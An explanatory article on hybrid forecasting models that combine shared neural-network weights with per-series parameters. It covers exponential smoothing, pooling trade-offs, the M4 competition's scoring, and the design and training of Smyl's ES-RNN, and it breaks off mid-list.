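# Forecasting models that combine shared network weights with per-series parameters

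## Local, global and hybrid forecasting models

A hybrid, or global-local, forecasting model predicts many time series at once, such as the sales of every product in a supermarket chain, using a large set of parameters shared by all the series and a few specific to each. The two older approaches are to fit a small local model to each series separately or to train one large global model, usually a neural network, on all of them together. Hybrids drew wide attention in 2018, when Slawek Smyl of Uber Technologies won M4, a forecasting competition with 100,000 series. Smyl's model, now known as ES-RNN, placed exponential smoothing, a classical method with parameters for each series, inside a neural network that the series shared.

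### Time series and exponential smoothing

A time series is a sequence of measurements in time order, usually at equal intervals, such as a shop's yearly sales or a city's hourly demand for electricity. The forecaster knows the values up to some point and wants to predict the next H values, where H is the forecast horizon. The organisers of the M4 forecasting competition asked for the next 6 values of yearly series, 18 of monthly series and 48 of hourly series.

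Forecasters describe a series by a few components. The level is roughly the current value of the series after averaging out random ups and downs. A trend is a long-term rise or fall in the level. Seasonality is a pattern that repeats over a fixed and known period, such as a peak in toy sales every December. Business cycles vary in length, so University of New Mexico's *Time series decomposition* classifies them as "cyclic" rather than seasonal.

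Simple exponential smoothing tracks the level and ignores the rest. Each time a new value arrives, the method takes a weighted average:

new level = α × new value + (1 − α) × old level

The smoothing coefficient α is a number between 0 and 1, and the forecast for every future period is the latest level. For example, a shop's sales over five years, in thousands of dollars, might be 100, 108, 104, 116 and 112. If the level starts at 100 and α is 0.5, the level in the second year is 0.5 × 108 + 0.5 × 100 = 104. The third year's sales equal the level, so it stays at 104. It then rises to 110 in the fourth year and 111 in the fifth, so the forecast for years six and seven is 111. With α at 0.25, the level would follow the data more slowly and end at about 107.4. With α at 1, the method repeats the last value, 112, which forecasters call the naive forecast.

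NIST's *Forecasting with Single Exponential Smoothing* writes the same rule another way: the new forecast equals the old forecast plus α times the error. The forecast for the fifth value was 110 and the value was 112, so the error was 2. With α at 0.5, the next forecast is 110 + 0.5 × 2 = 111. α sets how much of each error the method treats as lasting. For hybrids, it matters that the right α surely differs from one series to another and that five observations are not much to estimate it from.

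Other members of the exponential smoothing family add components. Holt's method keeps a slope as well as a level, with a coefficient for each, and extends the forecast along a straight line. A damped version gradually flattens this line because it tends to overshoot at long horizons, as Agathangelou, Trihinas and Katakis (2020) note in *A Multi-Factor Analysis of Forecasting Methods*. The plain average of the simple, Holt and damped forecasts, called Comb, was the benchmark that M4 entrants had to beat. Seasonal versions keep a factor for each position in the year. If December normally runs at 1.3 times the level, the method divides December's sales by 1.3 before updating the level. It then adjusts the 1.3 using another smoothing coefficient and multiplies next December's forecast by the result.

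### Training one network on many series

A neural network is a formula that uses many adjustable numbers, called weights, to turn a list of input numbers into a list of output numbers. To train one for forecasting, a program slides a pair of windows along each series. The input window might cover 12 consecutive months and the output window the next 18, so a series of 60 months yields 31 input-output pairs. The shortest of M4's 48,000 monthly series had 42 months, which yields 13 pairs, so the whole collection yields more than 600,000, far more than any single series.

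Training starts from random weights. The program runs a small random batch of input windows through the network and measures how far the outputs fall from the true output windows. It then uses back-propagation, which applies the chain rule of calculus backwards through the network, to calculate how a slight change in each weight would affect that error. It adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error and repeats the process with new batches until the error stops improving. This method, called stochastic gradient descent, is the default way to train a neural network according to *Neural forecasting* (Benidis, Rangapuram and colleagues, 2020).

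A feed-forward network, the simplest kind, processes each window separately and carries nothing over from earlier windows of the same series, as Hewamalage, Bergmeir and Bandara (2019) point out in *Recurrent Neural Networks for Time Series Forecasting*. A recurrent network carries information forward in its state, a vector of numbers that it computes at each step of the series from the current input and the previous state. The weights stay the same at every step while the state changes, so the state serves as a running summary of the series so far. Smyl used a recurrent design called long short-term memory (LSTM), in which adjustable gates control what the state keeps and what it drops. The states in that model were 30 to 50 numbers long.

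### What is local and what is global

A local model takes its parameters from a single series. Exponential smoothing, as ordinarily used, is the standard example. A forecaster with 100,000 series estimates 100,000 values of the smoothing parameter α, each from its own series. Hewamalage and colleagues say such methods work well on little data because they have few parameters. But they object that a local model can't use information from other series, which hurts most when each series is short. Entrants in the M4 competition had only 13 observations for some yearly series.

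A global model has one set of parameters, estimated from many series together and applied to all of them. Semenoglou, Spiliotis and colleagues (2021) call this kind of training cross-learning in *Investigating the accuracy of cross-learning time series forecasting methods*.

One model does not mean one forecast, though it is easy to read the word "global" that way. In the notation of Benidis and colleagues, slightly simplified, the forecast for series i is

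forecast for series i = f(past values of series i; Φ)

where Φ stands for all the weights. The past values carry the label i and Φ does not. A toy version with a single shared weight makes the point: forecast the last value plus 0.5 times the last change. A series that went from 100 to 110 gets a forecast of 115, and a series that went from 50 to 40 gets 35. The weight is the same and the forecasts move in opposite directions. A global neural network does this with a far more elaborate f, so it can respond to quite subtle differences in the recent past. What it cannot do is give different forecasts to two series with identical inputs, even if jumps tend to last in one and fade in the other. Much of the case for adding per-series parameters starts there.

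A hybrid model has both shared and per-series parameters. In *A hybrid method of exponential smoothing and recurrent neural networks*, Smyl (2020) divides the numbers inside a forecasting system into three kinds, a classification that is useful well beyond that model.

| Kind | Differs between series? | Changes along a series? | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local constant | Yes | No | Smoothing coefficients, starting seasonal factors |
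| Local state | Yes | Yes | Level, current seasonal factors, state of a recurrent network |
| Global constant | No | No | Network weights |

A hybrid model has local constants alongside global ones. Training sets each local constant for one series, and the model uses it for no other. Ordinary exponential smoothing has local constants and local states. A global recurrent network also has local states, but it isn't a hybrid because its constants are all global. Its states are computed by applying the shared weights to each series' data, not fitted separately, so any two series with the same history would have the same state. ES-RNN is a hybrid because, for each quarterly series, it fits two smoothing coefficients and four starting seasonal factors alongside a network with many thousands of shared weights.

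Smyl's terms differ slightly from those used here. In the paper, "hybrid" refers to the mixture of a statistical model with a neural network, and "hierarchical" refers to having both global and local parameters. A model can be hybrid in Smyl's sense without being hierarchical. For example, Benidis and colleagues describe an earlier design by Zhang that fits a classical statistical model (ARIMA) to a series and then trains a neural network on the remaining errors. Every parameter in it belongs to one series, so in the terms above it is a local model.

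"Hierarchical" has a second, more common meaning in forecasting, which concerns the data. A store's product sales add up to the store's total, store totals add up to a state's, and state totals add up to the company's. Such series form a hierarchy whichever model a forecaster uses, and the forecaster may want the forecasts to add up too. M5, the competition after M4, used data of this kind from ten American stores. The M4 series had no such structure that entrants could use. Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2019), in *Some forecasting principles from the M4 competition*, describe them as anonymous, with unknown and differing start dates. Smyl's method is hierarchical because it has parameters at two levels, and it does not sum series or forecasts.

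### Scoring the forecasts

An error of 5 is large for a series that hovers around 10 and trivial for one in the millions, so anyone averaging over many series needs a measure without units. M4 used two and combined them. Write y for a true value and ŷ for its forecast. The symmetric mean absolute percentage error divides each error by the average size of the true value and the forecast:

sMAPE = (100 / H) × sum over the horizon of |y − ŷ| / ((|y| + |ŷ|) / 2)

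The mean absolute scaled error, from Rob Hyndman and Anne Koehler's *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, divides the average error by the average error that a naive forecast made on the known part of the same series:

MASE = (average of |y − ŷ| over the horizon) / (average of |yₜ − yₜ₋ₘ| over the known values)

Here m is the length of the season, which is 12 for monthly data and 1 for yearly data. For monthly data, the yardstick is therefore the difference between each month's value and the value for the same month a year earlier.

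The overall weighted average, OWA, puts the two on one scale. It compares each with the score of Naive2, a method that removes any seasonality it detects, repeats the last value, and puts the seasonality back. Oreshkin, Carpov and colleagues (2019), in *N-BEATS*, write it as

OWA = ½ × (sMAPE / sMAPE of Naive2 + MASE / MASE of Naive2)

so that Naive2 itself scores exactly 1 and anything lower is an improvement.

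In the shop example, exponential smoothing forecasts 111 for both of the next two years. Naive2 has no seasonality to remove from yearly data and forecasts 112. Suppose the true sales are 108 and 110. The known values changed by 8, 4, 12 and 4 from year to year, so the denominator of MASE is the average of these changes, 7.

| | Smoothing (111) | Naive2 (112) |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | 3 and 1 | 4 and 2 |
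| sMAPE | 1.82 | 2.72 |
| MASE | 2 / 7 = 0.29 | 3 / 7 = 0.43 |
| OWA | 0.67 | 1 |

Smoothing's sMAPE is 0.670 times Naive2's and its MASE is 0.667 times Naive2's, so its OWA, the average of the two ratios, is about 0.67. The competition's organisers averaged sMAPE and MASE over all the series before taking these ratios, so a method can have a better OWA than another and still do worse on many series.

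Castle and colleagues show that sMAPE favours forecasts that are too high. If the true value is 100, a forecast of 110 gives an sMAPE of 9.5 and a forecast of 90 gives 10.5, because the higher forecast also increases the denominator. MASE doesn't have this bias, but on yearly data its denominator is the naive forecast's error one year ahead, while its numerator covers forecasts up to six years ahead. A MASE above 1 on a long horizon therefore doesn't mean that a method did worse than the naive forecast over the same horizon.

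### The M competitions

The forecasting researcher Spyros Makridakis started the series of contests that includes M4 and M5, and the M stands for his name. Makridakis, Fry and colleagues (2021) recall in *The future of forecasting competitions* that the first contest, in 1981, had seven participants, all of whom the organiser knew and invited by telephone or letter. It used 1,001 series. M3, published in 2000, used 3,003, and M4 in 2018 used 100,000 from business, finance, demography and other fields. M5 in 2020 covered retail sales and drew 8,229 participants across its two tracks. Participants in M6, which began in 2022, had to make forecasts about 50 American stocks and 50 exchange-traded funds over the following year.

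In all these contests, entrants forecast values they cannot look up. The M4 organisers released the earlier part of each series and withheld the last H values. Entries closed on 31 May 2018, and the withheld values were released on 4 July, according to the University of Nicosia's *M4 competition* page. M6 entrants forecast future prices, so the organisers had nothing to withhold.

Forecasters trust tests on withheld values more than a model's fit to past data, because a model with as many parameters as observations can reproduce a series perfectly and still forecast it badly. Entrants also run such tests themselves before submitting. Both Smyl and the Castle team held back a further H values from the end of the series to try their methods on. These tests become less reliable with repeated use, because someone who tries fifty network designs and keeps the one with the best score has partly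 fitted the design to the held-back values. Smyl thought it likely that this had happened with the winning architecture. The organisers' withheld values are a cleaner test because nobody could tune against them before the deadline.

M5 is only one test, covering one period. Castle and colleagues found that the ranking of simple methods on yearly data could switch when they moved the test period, even with 23,000 series. Makridakis and colleagues also say that M5's results, which come from one retailer's stores, may not carry over to a grocer in China or an online shop.

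The same authors liken forecasting competitions to laboratory experiments. The comparison is fair with regard to objectivity, but competitions are less suited to identifying causes. An experimenter usually changes one thing and holds the rest fixed, whereas two M4 entries might differ in their model, data rescaling, training procedure and number of forecasts averaged. The ranking shows which whole package forecast best. Testing whether per-series parameters were the reason requires removing them and leaving everything else unchanged.

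## Why one set of shared weights can fit a series poorly

Smyl added per-series parameters to a neural network to make its forecasts more specific to each series. Without them, networks trained across many series "average their responses too much", according to *M4 Forecasting Competition* (Smyl, Ranganathan and Pasqua, 2018), even with careful data preparation and recurrent designs. The post gives no figures for this, so it is a practitioner's impression. But statisticians know the same problem from much simpler models, where the error that averaging adds is easy to calculate.

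### The cost of a shared coefficient

Suppose two series, A and B, both fluctuate around zero with a variance of 1, which means that their squared values average 1. In each, the next value is a fixed fraction φ of the current one plus random noise:

y(t+1) = φ × y(t) + noise

For A, φ is 0.9, so high values come in long runs. For B it is 0.1, so the current value barely helps predict the next one. A forecaster who knows φ predicts φ × y(t), and the only error is the noise. The predictable part has a variance of φ², which leaves 1 − φ² for the noise. This is the lowest average squared error that any forecast from past values can have, and it equals 0.19 for A and 0.99 for B.

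Fitting a single coefficient to both series by least squares, which minimises the total squared error, gives 0.5. This is off by 0.4 for each series and adds 0.4² = 0.16 to each series' average squared error.

| | Error with its own φ | Error with the shared 0.5 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Series A (φ = 0.9) | 0.19 | 0.35 | 84% |
| Series B (φ = 0.1) | 0.99 | 1.15 | 16% |
| Average | 0.59 | 0.75 | 27% |

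The loss of accuracy is greatest for A, the series that was easy to forecast. More data would not help, because the best shared coefficient would still be 0.5 even with a thousand series of each type and centuries of observations.

The shared coefficient is exactly halfway only because the two series have equal variance. If the noise had a variance of 1 in both series instead, A would have a variance of 5.3 and B of 1.0. A would then have more influence on the fit, and the shared coefficient would rise to about 0.77. That would add 9% to A's squared error and 46% to B's. This is one reason to rescale every series before training a global model.

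### Pooling too little and too much

The table gives the separate models an unfair advantage, since they use the true φ, which a real forecaster has to estimate, perhaps from 13 observations. Statisticians call fitting each series separately "no pooling" and fitting one model to all of them "full pooling". *Ensembles of Localised Models for Time Series Forecasting* (Godahewa, Bandara and colleagues, 2020) summarises an argument by the statisticians Gelman and Hill that no pooling tends to overfit, especially where data are scarce, while full pooling tends to underfit and give every series an averaged prediction. Gelman and Hill often prefer partial pooling, which gives each series its own estimates but pulls them towards the group average.

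Pesaran, Pick and Timmermann (2024), in *Forecasting with panel data*, worked out the trade-off for linear models. With a large number of series, the average squared errors come to

separate models: noise + h / T

pooled model: noise + Δ

where T is the number of observations per series. The term h / T is the cost of estimating coefficients from limited data, and it shrinks as the series get longer. Δ is the cost of ignoring the differences between series, and it does not shrink however many series or observations there are.

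In a large collection of series like A and B, Δ is 0.16 and h is roughly the average noise, 0.59. Pooled and separate models are then equally accurate at about four observations per series, so separate models are more accurate at almost any realistic length. If the two values of φ were 0.6 and 0.4, Δ would be only 0.01 and h would be 0.74, and separate models would need about 74 observations per series to match pooling. Pooling can therefore be the better choice even when the forecaster knows that the series differ.

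At 74 observations, each approach adds 0.01 to the squared error. Averaging the two forecasts adds only about 0.005, because their errors have unrelated causes. The separate forecast suffers from an unlucky sample, and the shared one from the series' distance from the group average. The best weight on the separate forecast is close to Δ / (Δ + h / T), which is about a fifth with 20 observations and rises towards 1 as the series lengthens.

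Pesaran and colleagues found the same pattern in real data. For house prices in 362 American metropolitan areas, pooling lowered the average squared error by 8%, and separate models gave the worst forecasts in more than half of the areas. For 187 categories of consumer prices, separate models did worst on 44% of the series and the pooled model did worst on 40%, but the pooled model also did best on 20%. Pooling was therefore risky for any one series, and it did badly on those whose coefficients were far from the average. The most reliable method for consumer prices was empirical Bayes, a form of partial pooling that uses the data to set how far to pull each estimate towards the average. It beat the separate models on 98% of the categories and was never the worst method.

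### One function for every series

A global model that multiplies a single past value by a single coefficient is about the weakest possible. A better one could take a long stretch of a series' history, estimate how closely each value follows the one before, and multiply the latest value by that estimate. With enough history, it would forecast about 0.9 times the latest value for A and 0.1 times for B, with no per-series parameters.

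Montero-Manso and Hyndman (2021), in *Principles and Algorithms for Forecasting Groups of Time Series*, proved that for any local method and any finite collection of series, some global model gives exactly the same forecasts, however different the series are. The proof is that a single function can look up each series' history and return the forecast the local method made from it. This works even if two series have identical histories, because a local method gives the same forecast whenever it receives the same data.

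This works because the input is the series' own past. Sales of ice cream and umbrellas both depend on the temperature, but no single function of temperature alone can forecast both, because it would give the same forecast for each at 30 degrees. Adding past sales as an input allows the two forecasts to differ at the same temperature.

The theorem also assumes that the input is the whole history. If two series have the same last 12 values but differ earlier, a global model that takes only those 12 values must give them the same forecast, while a local method can give them different ones. Montero-Manso and Hyndman conclude that global models need longer memories than the local models they replace.

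Exponential growth is a case where the global function is simple enough to write down:

y(t+1) = y(t)² / y(t−1)

A series that grows by 5% a year, from 100 to 105, gets a forecast of 105² / 100 = 110.25. One that grows by 20%, from 100 to 120, gets 144, and one that halves, from 100 to 50, gets 25. All three forecasts are exactly right. A local model would have to estimate a growth rate for each series, whereas this formula gets the rate from the last two values.

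Noise makes the global formula less accurate. If measurement errors turn the first series' 100 and 105 into 103 and 102, the formula gives 102² / 103 = 101, a slight fall for a series that is growing by 5% a year. With small independent percentage errors in every value, the formula's average squared error is three times that of a forecaster who knows the growth rate and applies it to the latest value. Measuring growth over ten periods instead of one cuts the excess error, relative to that forecaster, from 200% to about 11%. A global formula can therefore still nearly match a forecaster who knows each series' rate, but it needs eleven past values instead of two.

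For most collections nobody can write the function down, and the theorem gives no way to find it, as Godahewa and colleagues point out. The lookup list in the proof doesn't help, because the forecaster has to produce all the local forecasts before compiling it, and once a new observation arrives, the list has no entry for the updated history. Training has to use noisy examples to find a function that works on future data.

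### Why a global model can afford to be complicated

The case for searching anyway rests on overfitting. Montero-Manso and Hyndman adapted a standard result from machine learning that limits how much worse a method can do on new data than on the data used to fit it. For K independent series with the equivalent of N independent observations each, and errors rescaled to lie between 0 and 1,

error on new data < error on known data + √((log C + log(2/δ)) / (2NK))

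with probability at least 1 − δ. C is the number of different functions that the method can choose from, and serves as the measure of complexity.

With local models, each added series multiplies C by the number of functions available for that series. If the forecaster picks one of three formulas for each of 1,000 series, there are 3¹⁰⁰⁰ possible combinations. A global method that picks one of the three for the whole collection has only three options. With N at 50 and δ at 0.05, the square root is 0.105 for the local method and 0.007 for the global one. The global method could choose among 3¹⁰⁰⁰ functions before its guarantee became as weak as the local one. By the same reasoning, for models that forecast from a weighted sum of past values, one global model with 2,000 past values is comparable to 1,000 local models that use two each. Within the same limit, a global method can also add complexity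 by using a more flexible type of model or by splitting the collection into parts.

This is a worst-case guarantee, and a better guarantee does not ensure better forecasts. It does help show where the disagreement with Smyl lies. Averaging raises the error on known data, because a shared function fits each series less closely. Overfitting widens the gap between that error and the error on new data. In tests on data from M4, two earlier M competitions and a tourism competition, Montero-Manso and Hyndman found that local models fitted the known data better than global models but lost more accuracy on new data, where the global models often forecast as well or better. On 617 monthly series from the first M competition, one linear formula with 25 coefficients beat the standard local methods, one of which used about 1,600 parameters.

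The paper also treats all 100,000 M4 series, from hourly to yearly, as one collection. This is a harder test because the shortest series limit the global models to 12 past values. The scores below are for forecasts one step ahead.

| Model | MASE |
|---|---|
| Global linear model | 0.928 |
| Global neural network | 0.815 |
| Local exponential smoothing | 0.764 |
| Local ARIMA | 0.762 |
| Global neural network with added features | 0.760 |

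Averaging hurt accuracy in this case, and the plain network was 7% worse than the best local method. The gap closed when the network also received the frequency of each series and other statistics calculated from its data, with no parameters fitted to individual series.

### Simulated series

It is hard to tell how much the series in a real collection differ, so Hewamalage, Bergmeir and Bandara (2020) generated artificial collections in *Global Models for Time Series Forecasting*. In the simplest experiment, each value was a weighted sum of the previous three values plus noise. Each collection held 100 series, which either all had the same three weights or each had their own. They compared local models of this weighted-sum type with pooled regression, which fits one set of weights to all the series, and with a global recurrent network, using 1,000 collections of each kind. The scores are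 sMAPE and are comparable only within a column because each column uses different data.

| Model and number of past values | Same weights, 18 observations | Same weights, 180 observations | Different weights, 180 observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local, 2 | 18.79 | 21.17 | 19.93 |
| Local, 3 | 19.53 | 21.22 | 19.95 |
| Local, 10 | 32.92 | 21.63 | 20.34 |
| Pooled regression, 3 | 17.71 | 21.07 | 21.72 |
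| Pooled regression, 10 | – | 21.08 | 21.72 |
| Recurrent network, 3 | 18.12 | 21.37 | 21.78 |
| Recurrent network, 10 | – | 21.22 | 20.88 |

Pooled regression performed best when the series were alike, by a clear margin with 18 observations and a tiny one with 180. On long series that differed from one another, the local models did better: pooled regression was 9% worse than the best of them, and the better network was 4.8% worse.

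In the last column, going from three past values to ten lowered the network's error from 21.78 to 20.88 but did not improve pooled regression. The next value depends only on the previous three, so the other seven can help only by giving evidence about which weights the series has, which the network could apparently use.

This test favoured local models because they had the right form and few parameters. Hewamalage and colleagues also simulated series that switch between formulas when they cross a threshold. Even when every series had different parameters, the local model of the correct type came last, with an sMAPE of 29.10 against 25.93 for the recurrent network. They attribute this to the series being too short, at 240 observations, to fit such a model. Differences between series favour local models only if each series is long enough to fit its own model.

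### Long windows in place of local parameters

Butera, De Felice and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Time Series Models Need Long Context Windows?*, offer an explanation of what those extra values do. They split global forecasting into two tasks: inferring which process generated the series, and forecasting the next value given that process. The best possible forecast is then a weighted average:

forecast = sum over all candidate processes of (probability of the process, given the input window) × (forecast under that process)

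Suppose, for example, that the noise in series A and B is normally distributed and the input is only the latest value, y. Both series have the same mean and variance, so y gives no information about which one it came from. The two are equally likely, so the best forecast is 0.5 × 0.9y + 0.5 × 0.1y = 0.5y, which has the same coefficient as the pooled regression. No neural network could do better from one value, so the averaging was not a defect of linear regression.

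A second value changes both the probability of A and the best coefficient. If the last two values are 1.0 and 0.9, the probability rises to 76% and the coefficient to 0.71. If they are 1.0 and −0.9, A is almost ruled out, because its noise is too small for such a jump, and the coefficient falls to 0.10. The coefficient tends to get closer to the true one with each further value.

Butera and colleagues proved more generally that if the next value depends on the previous P values, a global model needs more than P of them to reach the lowest possible error, unless P values are enough to identify the process that produced the series. They then trained networks on 1,000 simulated series in which the next value depended on the previous two. Local networks came close to the lowest possible error with a window of two, while the global network needed a much longer window. The global network also came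 close with a window of two when it was given 46 additional values from an older part of the same series, up to 50 steps further back. Values that old have almost no direct effect on the next one, so they must have helped the network identify the process.

A similar test used two foundation models, which are large networks trained on series from many fields and then applied to new ones. Each model received the last 24 hours of a series plus an older stretch that ended two weeks earlier. On most of the four datasets, lengthening the older stretch improved the forecasts in much the same way as lengthening an ordinary window.

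A long window is not enough if the model is too simple. When Butera and colleagues fitted a global linear model to a mixture of linear processes, it remained less accurate than the local models, even with a window of 300 values. The model has to estimate a coefficient from the window and multiply it by the latest values in that window, and this product is not a linear function of the window's values. This would also explain why using ten past values did not improve pooled regression in the earlier simulation.

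On this account, a long window gives a global model much of the benefit that a hybrid gets from per-series parameters, a comparison Butera and colleagues make themselves. The window works better for series that were not in the training data, because those series have no fitted parameters. For a fixed collection of series, Butera and colleagues consider models with local components, such as series embeddings, an effective way to improve accuracy and save computation.

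However, their simulated series ran to 10,000 steps, and many M4 series were far too short for a long window. A per-series parameter does not add data either, because it is estimated from the same few observations. A hybrid can add a formula chosen in advance. Exponential smoothing without seasonality needs one coefficient per series, while a global network has to learn from other series how to extract the equivalent from a short history. Montero-Manso and Hyndman otherwise favour global models, but they accept that when a forecaster already has this kind of knowledge, local models are usually the only way to express it.

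## An exponential smoothing model inside a shared recurrent network

In ES-RNN, exponential smoothing estimates the current level and seasonal pattern of each series. The program divides the data by these estimates and passes the result to a recurrent network, which forecasts how the series will move relative to its level. The program then multiplies the network's output by the level and seasonal pattern to convert it back to the original units. Training adjusts each series' smoothing coefficients and the network's weights together to reduce the forecast error.

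### The smoothing formulas

Smyl used three versions of the formulas, depending on how many seasonal patterns the data were likely to have. Yearly series have none, so they need only simple exponential smoothing. For series with one seasonal pattern, the formulas also include a factor s for each position in the season. The number of periods in a season, K, is 4 for quarterly data, 12 for monthly and 52 for weekly.

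level(t) = α × y(t) / s(t) + (1 − α) × level(t−1)

s(t+K) = β × y(t) / level(t) + (1 − β) × s(t)

The first line updates the level from the new value, y(t), and the second updates the factor for the same position in the next season. Hourly data tend to repeat both daily and weekly, so the model needs a second set of factors, u. Here K is 24 and L is 168, the number of hours in a week.

level(t) = α × y(t) / (s(t) × u(t)) + (1 − α) × level(t−1)

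s(t+K) = β × y(t) / (level(t) × u(t)) + (1 − β) × s(t)

u(t+L) = γ × y(t) / (level(t) × s(t)) + (1 − γ) × u(t)

Like Holt's method, the standard seasonal method, Holt-Winters, includes a slope. Smyl left the slope out because the network can produce a curved trend.

Suppose a quarterly series has a level of 100, and the new value is 132 in a quarter that normally runs at 1.2 times the level. Dividing by this seasonal factor gives 132 / 1.2 = 110. With α at 0.3, the new level is 0.3 × 110 + 0.7 × 100 = 103. The new value is 1.28 times this level, above the usual 1.2, so with β at 0.2 the factor for the same quarter next year rises to 0.2 × 1.28 + 0.8 × 1.2 = 1.216.

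### The parameters of each series

The local constants of a series with one seasonal pattern are two smoothing coefficients and one starting factor for each position in the season. *Fast ES-RNN* (Redd, Khin and Marini, 2019) gives the total for N series with a season of length S as N × (2 + S). A monthly series has 14 parameters, so M4's 48,000 monthly series have 672,000. The other rows of this table use the same formula.

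| Series | Coefficients | Starting factors | Number of series | Local parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 1 | 0 | 23,000 | 23,000 |
| Quarterly | 2 | 4 | 24,000 | 144,000 |
| Monthly | 2 | 12 | 48,000 | 672,000 |
| Weekly | 2 | 52 | 359 | 19,386 |
| Daily | 2 | 7 | 4,227 | 38,043 |
| Hourly | 3 | 192 | 414 | 80,730 |

The seven-day season in the row for daily series comes from Smyl's list of settings, although Smyl describes these series as non-seasonal in the text of the paper.

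The shared network for monthly series had roughly 75,000 weights if its input window covered 12 months, so the local parameters outnumbered the shared ones by about nine to one. Each series had only 14 local parameters, but that is still a lot to estimate from the shortest monthly series, which had 42 observations.

The starting factors matter most in short series, where they make up much of the seasonal pattern in the forecast. Each year, the update formula multiplies a starting factor's weight by 1 − β. With β at 0.2, about half of that weight remains after three years and about 1% after twenty.

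### Preparing the network's input

Inputs to a neural network should be of similar size, because in most networks training changes each weight in proportion to the signal passing through it, so small inputs have little effect on learning. The simplest remedy is to rescale each whole series to run from 0 to 1. Smyl objected that this hides the strength of a trend. A series that grows from 100 to 110 then looks much like one that grows from 100 to 200. In a series that has grown a lot, the early values also end up close to 0.

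ES-RNN instead rescales each window by the level at that point. The program takes an input window and the output window that follows it, and divides every value in both by the last level in the input window. It then divides each value by its own seasonal factor and takes the logarithm:

x = log(y / (level × season))

In the quarterly example, the latest value becomes log(132 / (103 × 1.2)) = 0.066, because it is about 7% above the product of the level and the seasonal factor. Values near the level become close to zero, whether the series is measured in dozens or millions. The logarithm also reduces the influence of extreme values, so a value ten times the level becomes 2.3 instead of 10.

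This normalization preserves the strength of the trend. If the level is close to the latest value, the starting value of 100 becomes log(100 / 110) = −0.10 in the first series and log(100 / 200) = −0.69 in the second.

Forecasters usually remove seasonality with a separate statistical procedure before training. Smyl chose not to, because such procedures tend to be least reliable at the end of a series, which matters most for the forecast, and because they were not designed with neural networks in mind. Leaving the seasonality in was not a good option either, since the M4 series came without dates and the network had no information about which values came from December.

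The output window is as long as the forecast horizon, and for seasonal data the input window covers at least one full season. The network also receives six numbers that mark the series' field (such as finance or demography), the only other information the organisers supplied. The code that Smyl and colleagues published also adds a little random noise to the inputs.

### The shared network

The network is a stack of LSTM layers, each passing its output to the next. In a dilated layer, each step uses the state from several steps back instead of the state from the previous step. With a dilation of 12 on monthly data, the calculation for this December uses the state from last December, so information does not have to pass through the eleven months in between.

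For monthly series, Smyl used four layers with dilations of 1, 3, 6 and 12. Shortcuts added the output of one layer to that of the next, which makes a deep stack easier to train. For yearly and weekly series, the network had two layers with an attention mechanism, which takes a weighted average of several past states and recalculates the weights at each step. A final linear layer converted the last state into one number for each period of the horizon, 8 for quarterly series and 18 for monthly.

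Smyl reported that ordinary LSTM layers did slightly worse than dilated ones, and that replacing the recurrent network with a non-recurrent one would have reduced accuracy more. The paper gives no figures for either comparison.

### From output to forecast

To turn the output into a forecast, the program reverses each step of the preparation:

forecast = exp(network output) × level × season

Suppose the network's first output in the quarterly example is 0.02 and the next quarter's seasonal factor is 0.9. The forecast is exp(0.02) × 103 × 0.9, or about 94.6. The level and seasonal factor alone would give 92.7, so the network raises the forecast by about 2%. If the network's output were zero for every period, the result would be a plain seasonal smoothing forecast, so the network learns how to adjust that forecast.

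Two series with the same prepared inputs, field and network state get the same output from the network, as in any global model. Their forecasts can still differ because their levels and seasonal factors do. Each series' coefficients also affect its inputs. If two series have identical histories but different values of α, their levels differ, so the network receives different inputs and may forecast different trends.

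### Training both parts together

In each training step, the program fetches the parameters of one series. It runs the smoothing formulas from the first observation to the last, prepares the windows, runs the network through them and measures the errors. Back-propagation and gradient descent then adjust both the series' own parameters and the network's weights. The program processes the next series with the updated network and that series' own parameters.

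In the quarterly example, suppose the next value is 98, so the forecast of 94.6 was too low. Raising α from 0.3 to 0.31 would have raised the level from 103 to 103.1 and the forecast by about 0.1, if the network's output had stayed the same. So this one error pushes α upwards. Back-propagation also accounts for how a new level changes the network's inputs, and it adds up the effects over all the windows in the series.

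Gradient descent could push a smoothing coefficient above 1 or a seasonal factor below 0, so the program stores unrestricted numbers and converts them. It applies the sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + exp(−x)), to get smoothing coefficients between 0 and 1. It applies the exponential function to get positive seasonal factors.

The levels and seasonal factors change whenever the coefficients do, so the program has to prepare every series again in each epoch (one pass through the training data). This slows training, but it allows training to adjust the preparation to improve the final forecast. A fitted α of 0.1 is therefore the value that worked well together with the network, and the best α for exponential smoothing alone could be quite different.

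Back-propagation works through a computation graph, a record of every operation between the parameters and the error. Many earlier neural network systems used one graph for every example. In ES-RNN, the graph differs between series because it contains each series' own coefficients and its length depends on the number of observations. Smyl therefore wrote the program in C++ with DyNet, a system that builds a new graph for each example. PyTorch and a newer mode of TensorFlow could also do this.

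Smyl's submitted forecasts were averages over many trained models. Smyl averaged each model's forecasts from the last four or five epochs, then averaged the results over six to nine training runs with different random starting values. For monthly and quarterly data, Smyl split the series in half in each run and trained a model on each half. For the other frequencies, Smyl used an ensemble of specialists, in which several models train on different, changing subsets of the series.

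### Correcting a bias

At first, Smyl trained the network on the absolute difference between output and target, since the preparation had already put all series on one scale. In tests on held-back values, the forecasts tended to be too high. Smyl thought the logarithm was the probable cause, because training measured errors in logarithms while the competition measured them in the original units. The remedy was the pinball loss:

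loss = τ × (target − output), if the output is too low

loss = (1 − τ) × (output − target), if the output is too high

With τ at 0.5, the loss is the same whether an output is too high or too low by a given amount. At 0.45, the setting for quarterly series, an output that is 0.1 too high adds 0.055 to the loss and one that is 0.1 too low adds 0.045. Training therefore pushes the output toward the target's 45th percentile, slightly below the median. If the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10%, this lowers the forecast by about 1.3%. The correction is the same for every series of a given frequency, so it doesn't adapt the model to individual series.

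M4 entrants could also submit intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time. Smyl trained separate models for these, with two outputs per period and a loss based on the competition's score for intervals.

### Keeping the level smooth

Minimizing forecast error alone can let the level absorb part of the seasonal pattern. If α is high, the level rises every December and falls every January. The prepared data then contain leftover seasonal movements, and Smyl found that the network overfitted them instead of learning the trend.

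Smyl therefore added a penalty for an uneven level, calculated in three steps:

1. Take the change in the logarithm of the level from each period to the next.
2. Take the differences between successive changes.
3. Square these differences and average them over the series.

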